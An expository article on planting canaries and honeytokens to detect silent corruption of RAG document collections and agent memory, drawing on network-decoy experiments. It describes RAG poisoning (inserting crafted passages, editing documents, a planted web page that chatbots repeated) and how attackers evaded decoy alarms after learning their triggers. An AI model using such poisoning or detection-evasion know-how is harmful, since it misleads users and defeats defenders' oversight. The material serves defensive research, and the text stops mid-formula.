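# Planted canaries as detectors of silent corruption in AI knowledge sources

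## What a canary detects, and how AI knowledge sources become corrupted

In computer security, a canary is an item that a defender plants in a system so that activity involving it signals a problem. The name comes from the birds that coal miners took underground to warn of toxic gas. A fake password in a configuration file is a typical canary. Because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, an attempt to do so means an intruder has probably read the file. Network defenders have set such traps for decades. AI systems now use stored text to answer questions and carry out tasks. Outsiders can sometimes add to or alter that text, and canaries might expose the tampering. Whether they can depends on what triggers a canary and how corruption changes the stored text.

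### Bait files and honeytokens

*Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats* (Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues, 2009) traces the first decoys in computing to Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who spent most of a year following an intruder through the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. The intruder, who first appeared in August 1986, used the laboratory's machines to reach military computers, and he disconnected too quickly for telephone technicians to trace him beyond a German city. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how staff kept him connected longer by writing several files of fictitious memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. They restricted access to the files' owner and the system manager, and set alarms to show who read them. The intruder found the files and spent more than an hour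 on them, which gave the technicians time to finish the trace. A few months later, a letter arrived addressed to a fictitious secretary named in the files.

The newer word "honeytoken" comes from Augusto Paes de Barros, who wrote to a mailing list on intrusion detection. Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded his message to a second list, for people who ran honeypots (computers set up for intruders to attack). Lance Spitzner then wrote an article on the idea, which Symantec (2003) published. His main example is a hospital with a huge patient database and hundreds of authorised users, where it is hard to tell snooping from proper use. The hospital adds a record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. No such patient exists, so an employee who opens the record is most likely snooping.

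A honeytoken is a canary made of data, such as a fake credential, record or file, that no one has a legitimate reason to use. A decoy document is a honeytoken in the form of a document placed among real ones. Everyday usage is looser. TechTarget, for example, treats honey tokens, canary traps and canary tokens as synonyms.

The Symantec article also mentions an older trick, in which map-makers are said to have drawn nonexistent towns to find out whether competitors were selling copies of their maps. A map-maker cannot see who looks at the map, but can look for the invented town in other people's products. A tripwire fact can work the same way. Someone plants an invented or uniquely worded fact to see whether it is repeated, altered or lost.

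### How AI systems read stored text

One of the two kinds of knowledge source that matter here is the document collection used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system answers a question by fetching passages from the collection and giving them to a language model along with the question. For example, a company's chatbot might draw its answers from forty pages of travel rules.

1. Software splits the pages into passages of a paragraph or so. One of them sets a limit of 140 euros a night for hotels.
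2. An embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. An employee asks how much she may spend on a room in Lyon. The system turns her question into a vector too.
4. The retriever scores each passage T against the question Q. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score as S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores. With k = 3 these might be the hotel limit, a rule on expensive cities and a rule on booking early.
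5. The language model receives the question and the three passages, and answers that she may spend up to 140 euros.

A passage can affect the answer only if it ranks in the top k. The score measures only resemblance to the question, so a false passage about hotel limits can rank as high as the true one. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that in many deployments the collection is fixed, its sources are known in advance and few people can write to it. Systems that search the open web lack these protections.

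The other store is agent memory, which an AI agent writes to and reads from across sessions. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools. For example, a user mentions that his sister might be allergic to peanuts, but says he would have to ask her. The agent writes a note, and a few days later a summarising step merges it with other notes about the family. The merged entry lists the sister as allergic to peanuts. Three weeks later, the user asks for a menu for her birthday, the system retrieves the entry, and the agent leaves out satay because it contains peanuts.

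In this example, a guess became a fact without any attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way for an authorised summariser to damage a record. The two stores differ here in a way that matters for canaries, because memories are routinely rewritten as part of their upkeep, while a passage in a document collection normally stays as its author left it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides that upkeep into consolidation (merging entries into more general ones), updating (resolving conflicts with new information) and forgetting (removing entries that are old, rarely used or uninformative).

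### Silent corruption and its four forms

Silent corruption is a harmful change to a knowledge source that produces no error and no visible failure. A recent experiment shows that an agent can withstand corruption it notices. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation and had it rewrite its memory every night from the day's transcript. Before each rewrite, he damaged up to 40 percent of the turns in the transcript. In some runs, he replaced real turns with passages of *Moby-Dick* or scattered stray words from the novel through them. The agent noticed this crude damage, and its recall across these runs was as good as with a clean transcript. In the one such run whose memory Zou examined for signs of this, he found 112 notes marking content as corrupted and no text from the novel.

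In other runs the corruption was plausible. A question about peaches became a question about cherries, or an old turn by the same speaker replaced a new one. Recall then fell from 76 to 60 percent, and the memory from the run that Zou checked contained only one warning note. Correct copies elsewhere in the transcript gave little protection. When at least one intact turn still contained the right answer, the agent got 40 percent of the questions right, compared with 75 percent without corruption. The counts of notes come from one run of each kind, so the exact ratio means little, but the model clearly tended to filter out text that looked wrong and to store plausible errors.

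Corruption can reach a source in four ways, and they leave different traces.

*Adding false documents* is the usual form of poisoning, which means adding or altering content in a knowledge source to change what the AI system says or does. Zou and colleagues, in their work on RAG, list routes such as a hostile website that a crawler picks up, fake news, and an insider with access to a company's files. A single page can be enough. Early in 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a page on his personal website ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota contest he had invented. Within 24 hours both ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*.

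An attacker can edit a document already in the source, for example by changing the hotel limit to 410 euros, while the page keeps its title, location and reputation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one attack that edits relevant documents and many that insert new ones. Public sources are vulnerable too. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents.

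*Deleted documents.* A missing passage may not cause an error, because a retriever of the kind described above returns the k best matches among the passages that remain. If the hotel limit is deleted, the next closest rule takes its place in the results and the model answers from that. Agent memory systems also delete entries routinely. Lin and colleagues warn that keeping entries based on how recently or how often the agent used them may preserve an attacker's entries and discard legitimate ones.

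*Harmless decay* is harmless only in the sense that nobody intends it. One variety is text that was right when written but has since gone out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy had reversed, and gave models the superseded document. Even when the models were not told to trust the document, it overturned 30 percent of the answers that a Llama model had right on its own and 37 percent for a Qwen model. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. Retrieval does little to filter out such text. In the benchmark study *HoH* (2025), search that ignored dates returned outdated information slightly more often than current information.

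The other kind of decay is bad summarising. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) notes that merging memories can lose details, their order in time, or the conditions under which they hold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the effect on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time with no memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and let it update a memory of lessons after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54 percent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, its accuracy did not drop. The solutions were correct in both cases, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting.

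### What a canary can register

A canary can respond to being read, to being changed, or to having influenced an output.

An access canary raises an alarm when someone reads or uses it. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an intrusion in April 2025 in which an attacker got into the company's automated software workflows and copied a set of secrets, including a planted key to an Amazon cloud account. The attacker ran a tool to check which keys worked, and its test of the planted key immediately alerted the security team. Access canaries can also detect theft of AI data. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos seeded two million AI prompts with canary tokens and found three breaches at providers. RAG systems and agent memories, however, are read constantly in normal operation. Indexing software opens every document, and the agent in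 Zou's experiment read its entire memory each morning. An access canary there needs some way to distinguish the system's own reading from anyone else's.

A change canary is content that the defender knows in advance and whose alteration or loss raises an alarm. Programs written in languages such as C use one against a common attack, in which an overlong input spills past the memory reserved for it. The compiler places a known value just before the data that the attacker wants to overwrite. If the value has changed by the time a function finishes, the program stops. This works because an input that spills over in sequence has to overwrite the canary before it reaches that data.

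An influence canary is content whose appearance in an output shows that the source holding it was in use. CanaryRAG, the method in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), inserts meaningless strings into the passages that a retriever has fetched, before the model sees them. Because such strings do not occur in ordinary text, if one turns up in an answer, the model has probably been copying private passages wholesale, and the system treats this as a violation. Germain's hot-dog ranking would have served as a tripwire fact of the same type, since the contest existed only on his page. The absence of a canary is weaker evidence, because a planted text can be publicly available and never appear in an answer. When a reporter at Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top, the AI tool went on naming Germain.

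The forms of corruption and the events fit together badly in places.

| What goes wrong | What happens to items already in the source | Canary that could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a false document | Nothing | An influence canary, if the new text crowds it out of an answer |
| Someone edits a document | One item changes | A change canary, if the edit falls on it |
| Someone deletes a document | One item disappears | A change canary, if it is the item that goes |
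| Text goes out of date | Nothing; the world changes | None, unless someone also updates the expected answer |
| Summarising distorts a memory | Many items change, most of them legitimately | A change canary, which normal upkeep also sets off |

### Why a poisoner may never meet a canary

Decoys work on networks because an intruder doesn't know where the valuable files are and has to search for them, which triggers the alarm. Stoll's intruder searched file systems for words such as "nuclear" and "norad", so a bait file full of defence jargon was bound to interest him. The attacker at Grafana Labs had to test stolen keys to learn which ones worked. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a decoy's contents may hardly matter, because an attacker may have to open it to judge whether it is real, and opening it sets off the alarm. But a decoy does need to be easy to find, and they propose measuring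 this by the average number of search steps before it comes into view.

An attacker can poison a document collection without altering anything already in it. In the attack that Zou and colleagues designed, the attacker cannot read the collection or query the model. He picks a question, writes passages that resemble it and contain his preferred answer, and gets them into the collection.

Two rates describe how a canary performs. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. Its false negative rate is the share of real attacks that raise no alarm. The second is the one at stake when an attacker adds five documents to a collection of a million. (The case is realistic, even a little generous to the defender: Zou and colleagues usually got the answer they wanted with five texts per question among 2.68 million.)

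Suppose the defender has hidden 1,000 canaries among the million documents. An attacker who edited five existing documents at random would hit at least one canary with probability 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. The defender can raise this low probability by planting more canaries. But an attacker who only adds documents reads and changes no canaries, so access and change canaries both have a false negative rate of 100 percent, however many the defender plants.

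Influence canaries have a small chance of detecting this attack. If the retriever passes on five passages, the attacker's five can fill every place for the chosen question and displace the passages that were there. A defender who regularly asks that question and knows the correct answer will see the answer change. But the attacker chooses the question, and a planted fact about hotel limits would be unaffected by five false passages that redirect payments to a supplier. Detection is more likely when the attacker wants wide effects, because some attacks that Xu and colleagues describe rely on a passage that ranks highly for many unrelated questions, and such a passage might well appear in a test about hotels.

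Stoll's case hints at a different remedy. The laboratory first noticed his intruder because someone had added a computer account with no billing address, and the accounting program could no longer balance its books. A record of what should exist had exposed an addition, which bait among the existing files could not have done. For a document collection, the equivalent would be a record of where every document came from and who admitted it. Few researchers have worked on controls at that stage. Among the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 attacks poison the source before retrieval, but only four defences protect it there.

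## How often decoys catch network intruders

Measuring how well decoys work requires counting the intruders they miss, which is nearly impossible on a live network. If a decoy triggers no alerts for a year, there may have been no intruders, or an intruder may have avoided it. The useful figures therefore come from experiments in which researchers let people attack a system and recorded what they did. The attackers were students and hired professionals who had nothing to lose if they set off an alarm, so the results probably overstate somewhat how often decoys catch real intruders.

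### Traps in a web shop

Companies were already selling decoy systems for websites in 2017, but Han, Kheir and Balzarotti found no experiment that had measured how often such systems missed attacks or raised false alarms. For *Evaluation of Deception-Based Web Attacks Detection*, they wrote a program that sits between a website and its visitors. It adds fake elements to each page the site sends and removes them from each request before it reaches the site, so the website itself doesn't have to change. Ordinary visitors don't notice, because the fakes are in the page's source code or in the background traffic between browser and server.

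The traps included extra cookies, hidden form fields, a username and password in the source code, and private-looking entries in robots.txt, a file that tells search engines which pages to skip. Some traps also imitated a security flaw. An attacker who typed a database command into one got back a realistic error message, which suggested that the attack was making progress. A few participants later ran automated break-in tools against these fake flaws.

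The test was an eight-hour contest in September 2016, in which 150 security students and professionals attacked a web shop that the organisers had filled with real vulnerabilities. The shop contained 12 traps and 15 "flags", pieces of text that a participant could reach only by exploiting a vulnerability.

Of the 150 participants, 84 set off at least one trap and 25 found at least one flag. Sixteen of those 25 set off a trap, 14 of them before finding a flag. The other nine never did, so the false negative rate among successful attackers was 36 percent. If only traps set off before the first flag count as detections, the misses rise to 11 of 25, or 44 percent. Both figures are imprecise because so few attackers succeeded. Nine misses out of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 55 percent.

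Skill seems to have made little difference to whether participants set off a trap, while the placement of the traps mattered a good deal more. Of the 125 participants who found no flag, 68 (54 percent) set off a trap, compared with 64 percent of those who found one, and that gap could easily be chance.

| Place in the shop | Traps | Participants who set one off |
|---|---|---|
| User agreement page | 2 | 56 |
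| Account interface | 1 | 22 |
| Shop login | 2 | 22 |
| Product comments | 1 | 16 |
| Configuration files | 5 | 14 |
| Forum login | 1 | 7 |

The contest's first puzzle was on the user agreement page at the shop's entrance, where a script kept visitors out until they had spent an hour reading the terms. Anyone who wanted to see the shop sooner had to tamper with that page, and the data it exchanged with the server contained two traps.

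By contrast, the order and payment pages had no traps, although many of the real flaws were there. Han and colleagues wanted to test early warning, and the organisers had asked them not to interfere with the real challenges. An attacker who concentrated on the payment page could not trigger a trap there, so the 36 percent partly reflects this layout. The researchers suspect that more traps would have caught more people, but warn that too many would alert attackers.

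Other features of the contest probably raised the detection rate. Players were racing for points and had no reason to be quiet, so a careful intruder might well set off fewer traps. They also had to explore an unfamiliar site, whereas a script that targets a known flaw sends only the request that exploits it. Han and colleagues expected such scripts to set off no traps, so they did not try to measure detection with the automated attacks that reach any public website.

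The researchers measured false alarms separately, by putting similar traps into a content management system that a company used for 13 of its projects. From December 2016 to June 2017, 258 employees used the system, and none of them set off a trap. The system did raise four alerts, but these were correct detections, all caused by one outside address that was scanning the site for known weaknesses. Having no false alarms among 258 users does not prove that the false alarm rate is zero. The result is also partly due to the design, because users could not see the traps. Employees could see a decoy document that appeared in their company's search results, and could open it by accident.

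### A red team that read the manual

Decoys can also be whole machines, or imitations of them. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) summarises a series of experiments with such decoys. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, a researcher at the US National Security Agency, first studied a red team of three professionals who attack networks to test them. The team attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart. They had to map the network, find interesting material and extract it, and they thought aloud while researchers recorded them.

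In the first phase, nobody had told the team of three attackers about the decoys, which made up 19 percent of the machines on that part of the network. The decoys drew 83 percent of the team's exploits (attempts to break in through a flaw). Per machine, a decoy attracted about twenty times as many attempts as a real computer. Repeated attempts on the same decoys may have inflated the 83 percent figure. The team was picking the targets that looked most vulnerable, which at the time meant computers running Windows XP, and some of the decoys posed as Windows XP machines. The many failures bothered the attackers, but they tended to blame their typing or their tools.

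Before the second phase, the researchers told the three-person team that the network contained decoys and that these had fooled them in the first phase. The team became more cautious and switched from targeting Windows XP machines to Windows 7 ones. This didn't help, because both groups contained decoys and the team still couldn't tell which machines were fake.

In the third phase, the researchers again told the attackers to expect decoys but had removed them all. The attackers spent much of their time looking for machines that behaved oddly. They labelled several real computers as decoys with great confidence and never worked out that there were none.

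The fourth phase is the most informative for anyone who wants to use decoys as an alarm. The team received the decoy product's user guide and marketing material in advance, but still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected. However, they learned from the guide what triggered an alert, and they avoided every trigger without knowing which machines were fake. They did this by falling back on slower, older methods and sending no packets over the network.

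Ferguson-Walter counts this as a partial win for the defender, who gains time to find the intruder by other means. That is fair if the defender has other means. But purely as an alarm, the decoys went from catching the team to missing it completely, even though they were no less convincing than before.

With only three participants, the study can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. It also had no comparison group, and the same team took part in every phase, so what they learned in one phase affected the next.

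### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes a much larger follow-up experiment with more than 130 professional red teamers over two days. The researchers independently varied whether decoys were present and whether they told participants that there might be deception. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, by Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), analysed one full day of attacks by 123 of the participants.

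Each participant worked alone on a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For 60 of the 123 participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. The decoys answered network scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attempt to break into one failed, and even a single packet sent to one raised an alert. About half of each group read an extra sentence in their instructions: "There may be deception on the network."

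Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before breaking into a real machine. The alerts came after an average of 21 minutes for participants who had not read the warning and 12 minutes for those who had. Participants first aimed Metasploit, the attack tool they used most, at a specific real machine after about 129 minutes without the warning and 175 minutes with it, though that difference was not statistically significant. A defender watching the alerts would typically have had an hour and a half or more to react.

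This perfect score was probably due more to the sensitivity of the alarm than to the appeal of the decoys. Half of the machines were decoys, and 52 percent of the commands that contained a machine's address targeted a decoy, about what random choice would produce. The red team in the earlier case study had favoured decoys far more heavily. But an alarm this sensitive can catch intruders who have no preference for decoys, because anyone who scans a network of a hundred machines to see what is there contacts all fifty decoys.

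Participants who had read the warning aimed Metasploit at an average of 3.4 decoys, twice as many as those who had not. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that the vague wording made people curious, and they went looking for the deception. One participant wrote afterwards, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". In the case study, a specific warning about decoys had made the team more careful instead.

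Keeping the existence of decoys secret therefore seems to matter less than defenders tend to assume. The red team's manual in the fourth phase was more damaging because it explained how the alarm worked.

Decoys also appear to have protected the real machines, though this evidence is weaker. Thirteen of the 63 participants on networks without decoys copied valuable files, compared with 6 of the 60 who faced decoys, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers added decoys to the 50 real machines, as defenders would in practice, rather than replacing half of them. Some of the benefit therefore comes from participants having twice as many machines to work through.

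The decoys also helped conventional detection. When the researchers replayed the recorded traffic through an intrusion detection system, which looks for known signs of attack, the system raised 42 percent more alerts per person on the networks with decoys.

The study's main limits are the short time and the lack of opposition. Participants had two days, but only 12 percent said their jobs usually last one or two days. The hurry probably made them less cautious. The network had no live defenders, and conspicuous activity had no consequences. Few participants correctly identified a decoy in the time they had, and none seems to have used that knowledge to avoid others. An intruder with several weeks might do better. All the participants worked for American companies, and criminals or foreign intelligence services may behave differently.

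In a related experiment, *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues tested deception on individual computers rather than in extra machines. They asked participants to steal information from a virtual network. When the deception was active, fewer participants succeeded, and they reported more confusion and surprise. According to Ferguson-Walter, they also spent three and a half times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines. These results are good reasons to use decoys as an obstacle, but they don't measure a detection rate, because an intruder can spend time on a decoy that nobody is monitoring.

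### Evidence from working networks

Decoys are much more common outside the laboratory than in it, but there are far fewer figures on how often they catch intruders there. In *Using decoy documents to detect masquerade attacks*, Berdychowski exposed a server with decoy documents to real attackers on the internet and concluded that such files can usefully complement intrusion detection systems. In the largest recent effort, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers of decoy products, and published its lessons in December 2025.

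Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists five findings, none of which is a detection rate. The first is that outcome measures are "not always easy to generate" and still need development. An organisation that doesn't know how many intruders it has had cannot work out what share its decoys caught.

Decoys will probably work less well for a company that installs them and forgets about them than they did in the experiments, where researchers set them up carefully and made sure they recorded every contact. The NCSC warned that badly configured decoys can miss threats, give a false sense of security and even help attackers get in, and that decoys need constant tuning.

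The trials also showed that 90 percent of organisations would rather not advertise their decoys. Yet the NCSC sees evidence that attackers lose confidence when they know a company uses decoys. This is consistent with what happened to the red team in its second and third phases.

The NCSC concluded that there was a compelling case for using more deception. To build evidence at national scale, its plans include two million honeytokens, 200,000 simple decoys in cloud systems and another 20,000 inside internal networks. A deployment this large should provide a lot of evidence about which decoys attackers touch, but it will provide less about intruders the decoys miss, unless investigators can reconstruct intrusions discovered by other means and check which decoys the intruder passed.

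The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued its first guidance on decoys on 16 September 2026. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) reports that the 22-page document grew out of discussions with the agency's threat hunters and penetration testers. Chris Butera, who heads CISA's cybersecurity division, called decoys "very low-cost but actually high-fidelity". The experiments give some support to this judgement by experienced practitioners, but it isn't a measured detection rate.

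Many intruders log in with stolen but valid credentials and use the administrative tools already on the machine, so their activity looks normal. *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) describes some of the decoys that the guidance suggests for catching them, such as fake administrator credentials, decoy folders on executives' desktops or a bogus spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a shared drive. Defenders can also leave "breadcrumbs", such as a saved connection or a mention in a document, that lead an intruder towards the decoy.

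According to the guidance, a good tripwire meets four conditions: it reflects the behavior of likely attackers, touching it looks different from normal activity, existing monitoring can detect the contact, and staff know in advance how to respond to an alert. The Tularosa decoys would have easily met the first three. Nobody tested the fourth, because there were no defenders to respond.

Most organisations can still ignore decoys. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026), a long-standing fan of deception, says he has not seen any major security framework, contract or insurance policy require it. He cites an analyst at the research firm Forrester who said in 2018 that decoys had met a lukewarm reception because they gave most companies one more thing on the network to look after. Bigger security companies have since bought four of the five vendors that another analyst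 recommended in 2021. Zeltser doubts that the current revival will make decoys standard, because defenders have more urgent problems. Low adoption helps explain why there is so little evidence from the field.

He thinks decoys might matter more now mainly because AI-assisted attacks are so fast. In a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, AI did most of the work and at its peak sent thousands of requests, often several per second. The experiments with red teams all tested people, and Ferguson-Walter attributes the decoys' success to human limitations. An AI agent may lack some of these, such as the tendency to doubt its own typing. But an attacker that quickly tries everything in reach could well hit a decoy sooner than a person would.

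### Why these rates depend on exploration

The more machines an intruder has to try while searching a network, the more likely he is to hit a decoy. If a share d of the machines are decoys and the intruder contacts n machines at random, the chance of touching at least one decoy is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. When 19 percent of the machines are decoys, as in the red-team case study, ten contacts give an 88 percent chance. At Tularosa's 50 percent, five contacts give a 97 percent chance.

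Real intruders don't choose at random, and good bait raises the odds that each contact will be with a decoy. But the chance of catching an intruder depends mostly on the number of contacts, and one who makes no exploratory contact has no chance of touching a decoy, however many there are. A script written to exploit a specific known flaw works this way. The red team came close to it in the fourth phase by sending nothing over the network.

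The experimental rates are therefore a reasonable guide to how often decoys would catch someone stealing from or snooping in a knowledge source. A thief who copies a company's whole document collection is like a Tularosa participant scanning the entire network, because he picks up every decoy along with the real documents. An employee browsing for interesting files is more like the contest players, about half of whom set off a trap. A thief who wants one contract and knows its title may open only that file and avoid every decoy.

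CISA's second condition raises a problem even when decoys are meant to catch thieves. Any contact with a decoy machine is suspicious, but a RAG system's own indexing software routinely opens decoy documents. A decoy that triggers an alert only when someone tries to use it, such as a fake password, avoids this problem.

The experiments are a poor guide to catching poisoners, because someone who only adds documents makes no contact with decoys. An attacker who wants to edit an existing page has to find it first, so a search for the hotel limit might lead him to a decoy on the same subject, but only if the defender had guessed which subject he would choose.

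The exception is a poisoner who must break into the company's network to get permission to write to the collection. He has to explore the network like any other intruder, so decoys there have the same chance of catching him. A company worried about this kind of poisoning may get more from decoys on the route to its document store than from decoys inside it.

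## False alarms, rare attacks and how to measure a canary

Decoys miss some intruders, but much of their appeal comes from the idea that staff can trust the alarms they do raise. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to Honeytokens* makes the strongest claim, that an alert system built on honeytokens "will not have any false positives", since only an unauthorised user should ever access one. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on making honeytokens more convincing, calls any interaction with one an "unambiguous policy violation".

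Early advocates made more careful claims. In 2003 Spitzner suggested that a honeypot might produce five or ten alerts a day in an organisation used to 5,000, and that most of the honeypot's alerts would deserve action. In his article for Symantec he proposed planting a fake credit card number in a database and watching the network for it, and he expected few or no false positives.

The reasoning holds if nothing legitimate ever touches the canary. A defender can decide who should touch it, but any employee or program with access might do so anyway, including programs installed later. For example, the alarm on the invented card number goes off when the number passes between two machines, so a nightly backup that copies the database over an unencrypted connection would trigger it.

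The premise can fail even for a fake key that raises an alarm only when someone tries to use it, because a company's own security staff may run tools that search for leaked keys and test them.

### Decoys among people's own files

Researchers at Columbia University spent years testing decoy documents against masqueraders, people who use a computer under someone else's login. Each decoy carries a hidden code that software computes from the document's contents and a secret key, while ordinary files carry random strings that look the same. When a program loads a file, a sensor recomputes the code and raises an alarm if it matches the one in the file. An intruder without the key can't identify the decoys by looking at the codes.

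In one test, Bowen and colleagues put 108 decoys on a Windows computer that also held 2,000 ordinary PDF files. The sensor recognised every decoy that a program loaded. Antivirus scans also opened decoys, which set off false alarms. The sensor had correctly detected that a program opened the decoys, although that did not prove there was an intruder. The researchers started work on ignoring antivirus scans and suggested filtering out backup jobs too. Such filters can prevent false alarms from known programs, but an intruder could use an exempted program to open decoys undetected.

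In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues tested decoys on strangers. They set up Linux machines with realistic home directories, added decoys with names such as "stolen passwords", and posted logins for the machines on web forums, posing as a careless novice. Twenty people logged in during the first week. Nearly all opened decoys among their first few files, but only five set off an alarm, because setting one off required using a fake login from a decoy.

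An unknown number of the visitors were merely curious and should not have set off an alarm. We therefore can't tell how many of the 15 visitors who set off no alarm the decoys missed, and we can't treat the 25 percent who did set one off as a detection rate. An alarm on opening the file would have caught almost everyone, including the curious. Requiring someone to use the bait reduces false alarms but misses anyone who only reads the file.

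The best figures on accidental alarms come from two studies that Malek Ben Salem and Salvatore Stolfo published in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011). *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) gives the details. In one study, 52 computer science students planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys on their own computers, which they kept using for about a week. In the other, 40 volunteers played intruders and searched a laboratory computer with more than 100,000 files for personal information worth stealing.

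| Decoys per computer | Accidental touches by 13 owners | Average touches per simulated intruder | Average time to first touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 7.1 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 9.0 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 9.6 | 1.3 minutes |

Every simulated intruder touched a decoy within ten minutes. Going from 20 decoys to 40 didn't catch them any sooner, but it quadrupled the accidental touches, so Ben Salem recommends 20. Accidental touches seem to grow faster than the number of decoys, but the evidence is thin because one person caused nine of the 24 touches in the largest group.

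The placement of the decoys mattered a great deal. Those in the Downloads folder produced the most false alarms, followed by those in the music folder, probably because media players opened them while looking for new songs. Decoys in one location caught 28 intruders with no false alarms, while those in four others caused several false alarms and caught nobody. A defender could reduce false alarms considerably by moving a few files, but only after learning which ones people and programs tend to open.

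Overall, the owners set off about 0.8 false alarms per person per week. Ben Salem finds this very encouraging, and it is for someone guarding a single laptop, but a security team watching a thousand laptops would get nearly 800 false alarms a week. The students had also chosen the decoys' names and locations themselves, an advantage that colleagues on a shared drive would lack. One student, for example, named a file TaxReturnSylvia.pdf because he knew nobody called Sylvia.

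In *Lost in Translation*, Voris, Boggs and Stolfo proposed writing decoys in a language that the organisation doesn't use, leaving only enticing names in English. They expected employees to see at once that such a file was not theirs. A thief would have to copy the text out to translate it, which is a clearer sign of bad intent than opening a file.

Voris and colleagues measured how well machine translation hides the source of a decoy's text. They translated passages from five web articles through up to five languages and back into English. The longest stretch shared with the original fell to 12 percent of the passage after one translation and 7 percent after two. A Hebrew teacher rated the intelligibility of passages translated once or twice at 5 out of 10. They did not test whether employees set off fewer false alarms. Foreign-language decoys might reduce false alarms from people, but not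 from antivirus scanners, which open files regardless of language.

### Canaries that a machine reads by design

The premise is weaker still in a RAG system, where the indexer opens every decoy. If a company with 1,000 access canaries rebuilds its index, for example to switch to a new embedding model, it could get 1,000 false alarms in one night. Ben Salem had a smaller version of this problem and let the desktop search tools index the decoys before the simulated intruders arrived. Indexing the decoys once isn't enough for a company, so it has to exempt the indexer's account permanently, which also exempts any intruder who takes over that account.

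False alarms from retrieval are harder to prevent. Suppose a company plants a decoy called "Confidential hotel allowances for executives" to catch employees who snoop through its chatbot. The decoy has to resemble the questions snoopers might ask, because the retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question. It may therefore also come up when an employee innocently asks what she can spend on a room in Lyon. She hasn't opened the decoy and has no way to stop the chatbot from retrieving it. If the chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day and one innocent question in 1,000 brings up a canary, staff get about two false alarms a day.

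Such a retrieval can also damage the answer. Bowen and colleagues define non-interference as the requirement that decoys not change a legitimate user's chance of reaching a real document. A decoy that takes one of the retriever's k places can push out the passage with the correct limit, and the language model may repeat the invented allowance as fact. On a laptop, the owner avoids most such confusion by remembering which documents are fake, but a language model has no such memory.

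The company could give the retriever a list of canaries to skip. This would stop false alarms from innocent questions, but the canaries would then catch only people who open the files directly, not those who snoop through the chatbot. Skipping them makes sense if the company worries more about stolen files than about misuse of the chatbot.

AI agents can both read a canary and act on it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes honeytokens that sit among the real credentials an agent can see, and tracks two errors separately. α is the share of harmless outputs that the detector flags, and β is the share of leaked honeytokens that it misses. If the agent can see m real credentials and k honeytokens, and an attacker picks one of them at random, the chance of catching the theft is

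k/(m + k) × (1 − β).

With three real credentials, one honeytoken and a β of 10 percent, this comes to 22.5 percent. With nine honeytokens, it rises to 67.5 percent. But the agent might also repeat or try the extra honeytokens during honest work, so a defender who adds them should measure α again.

### When most alarms are false

A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee that most alarms are real. The share of alarms that come from real attacks is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common attacks are. If p is the share of review periods that contain an attack, c the share of attacks the canary catches and f the false positive rate, then

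positive predictive value = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

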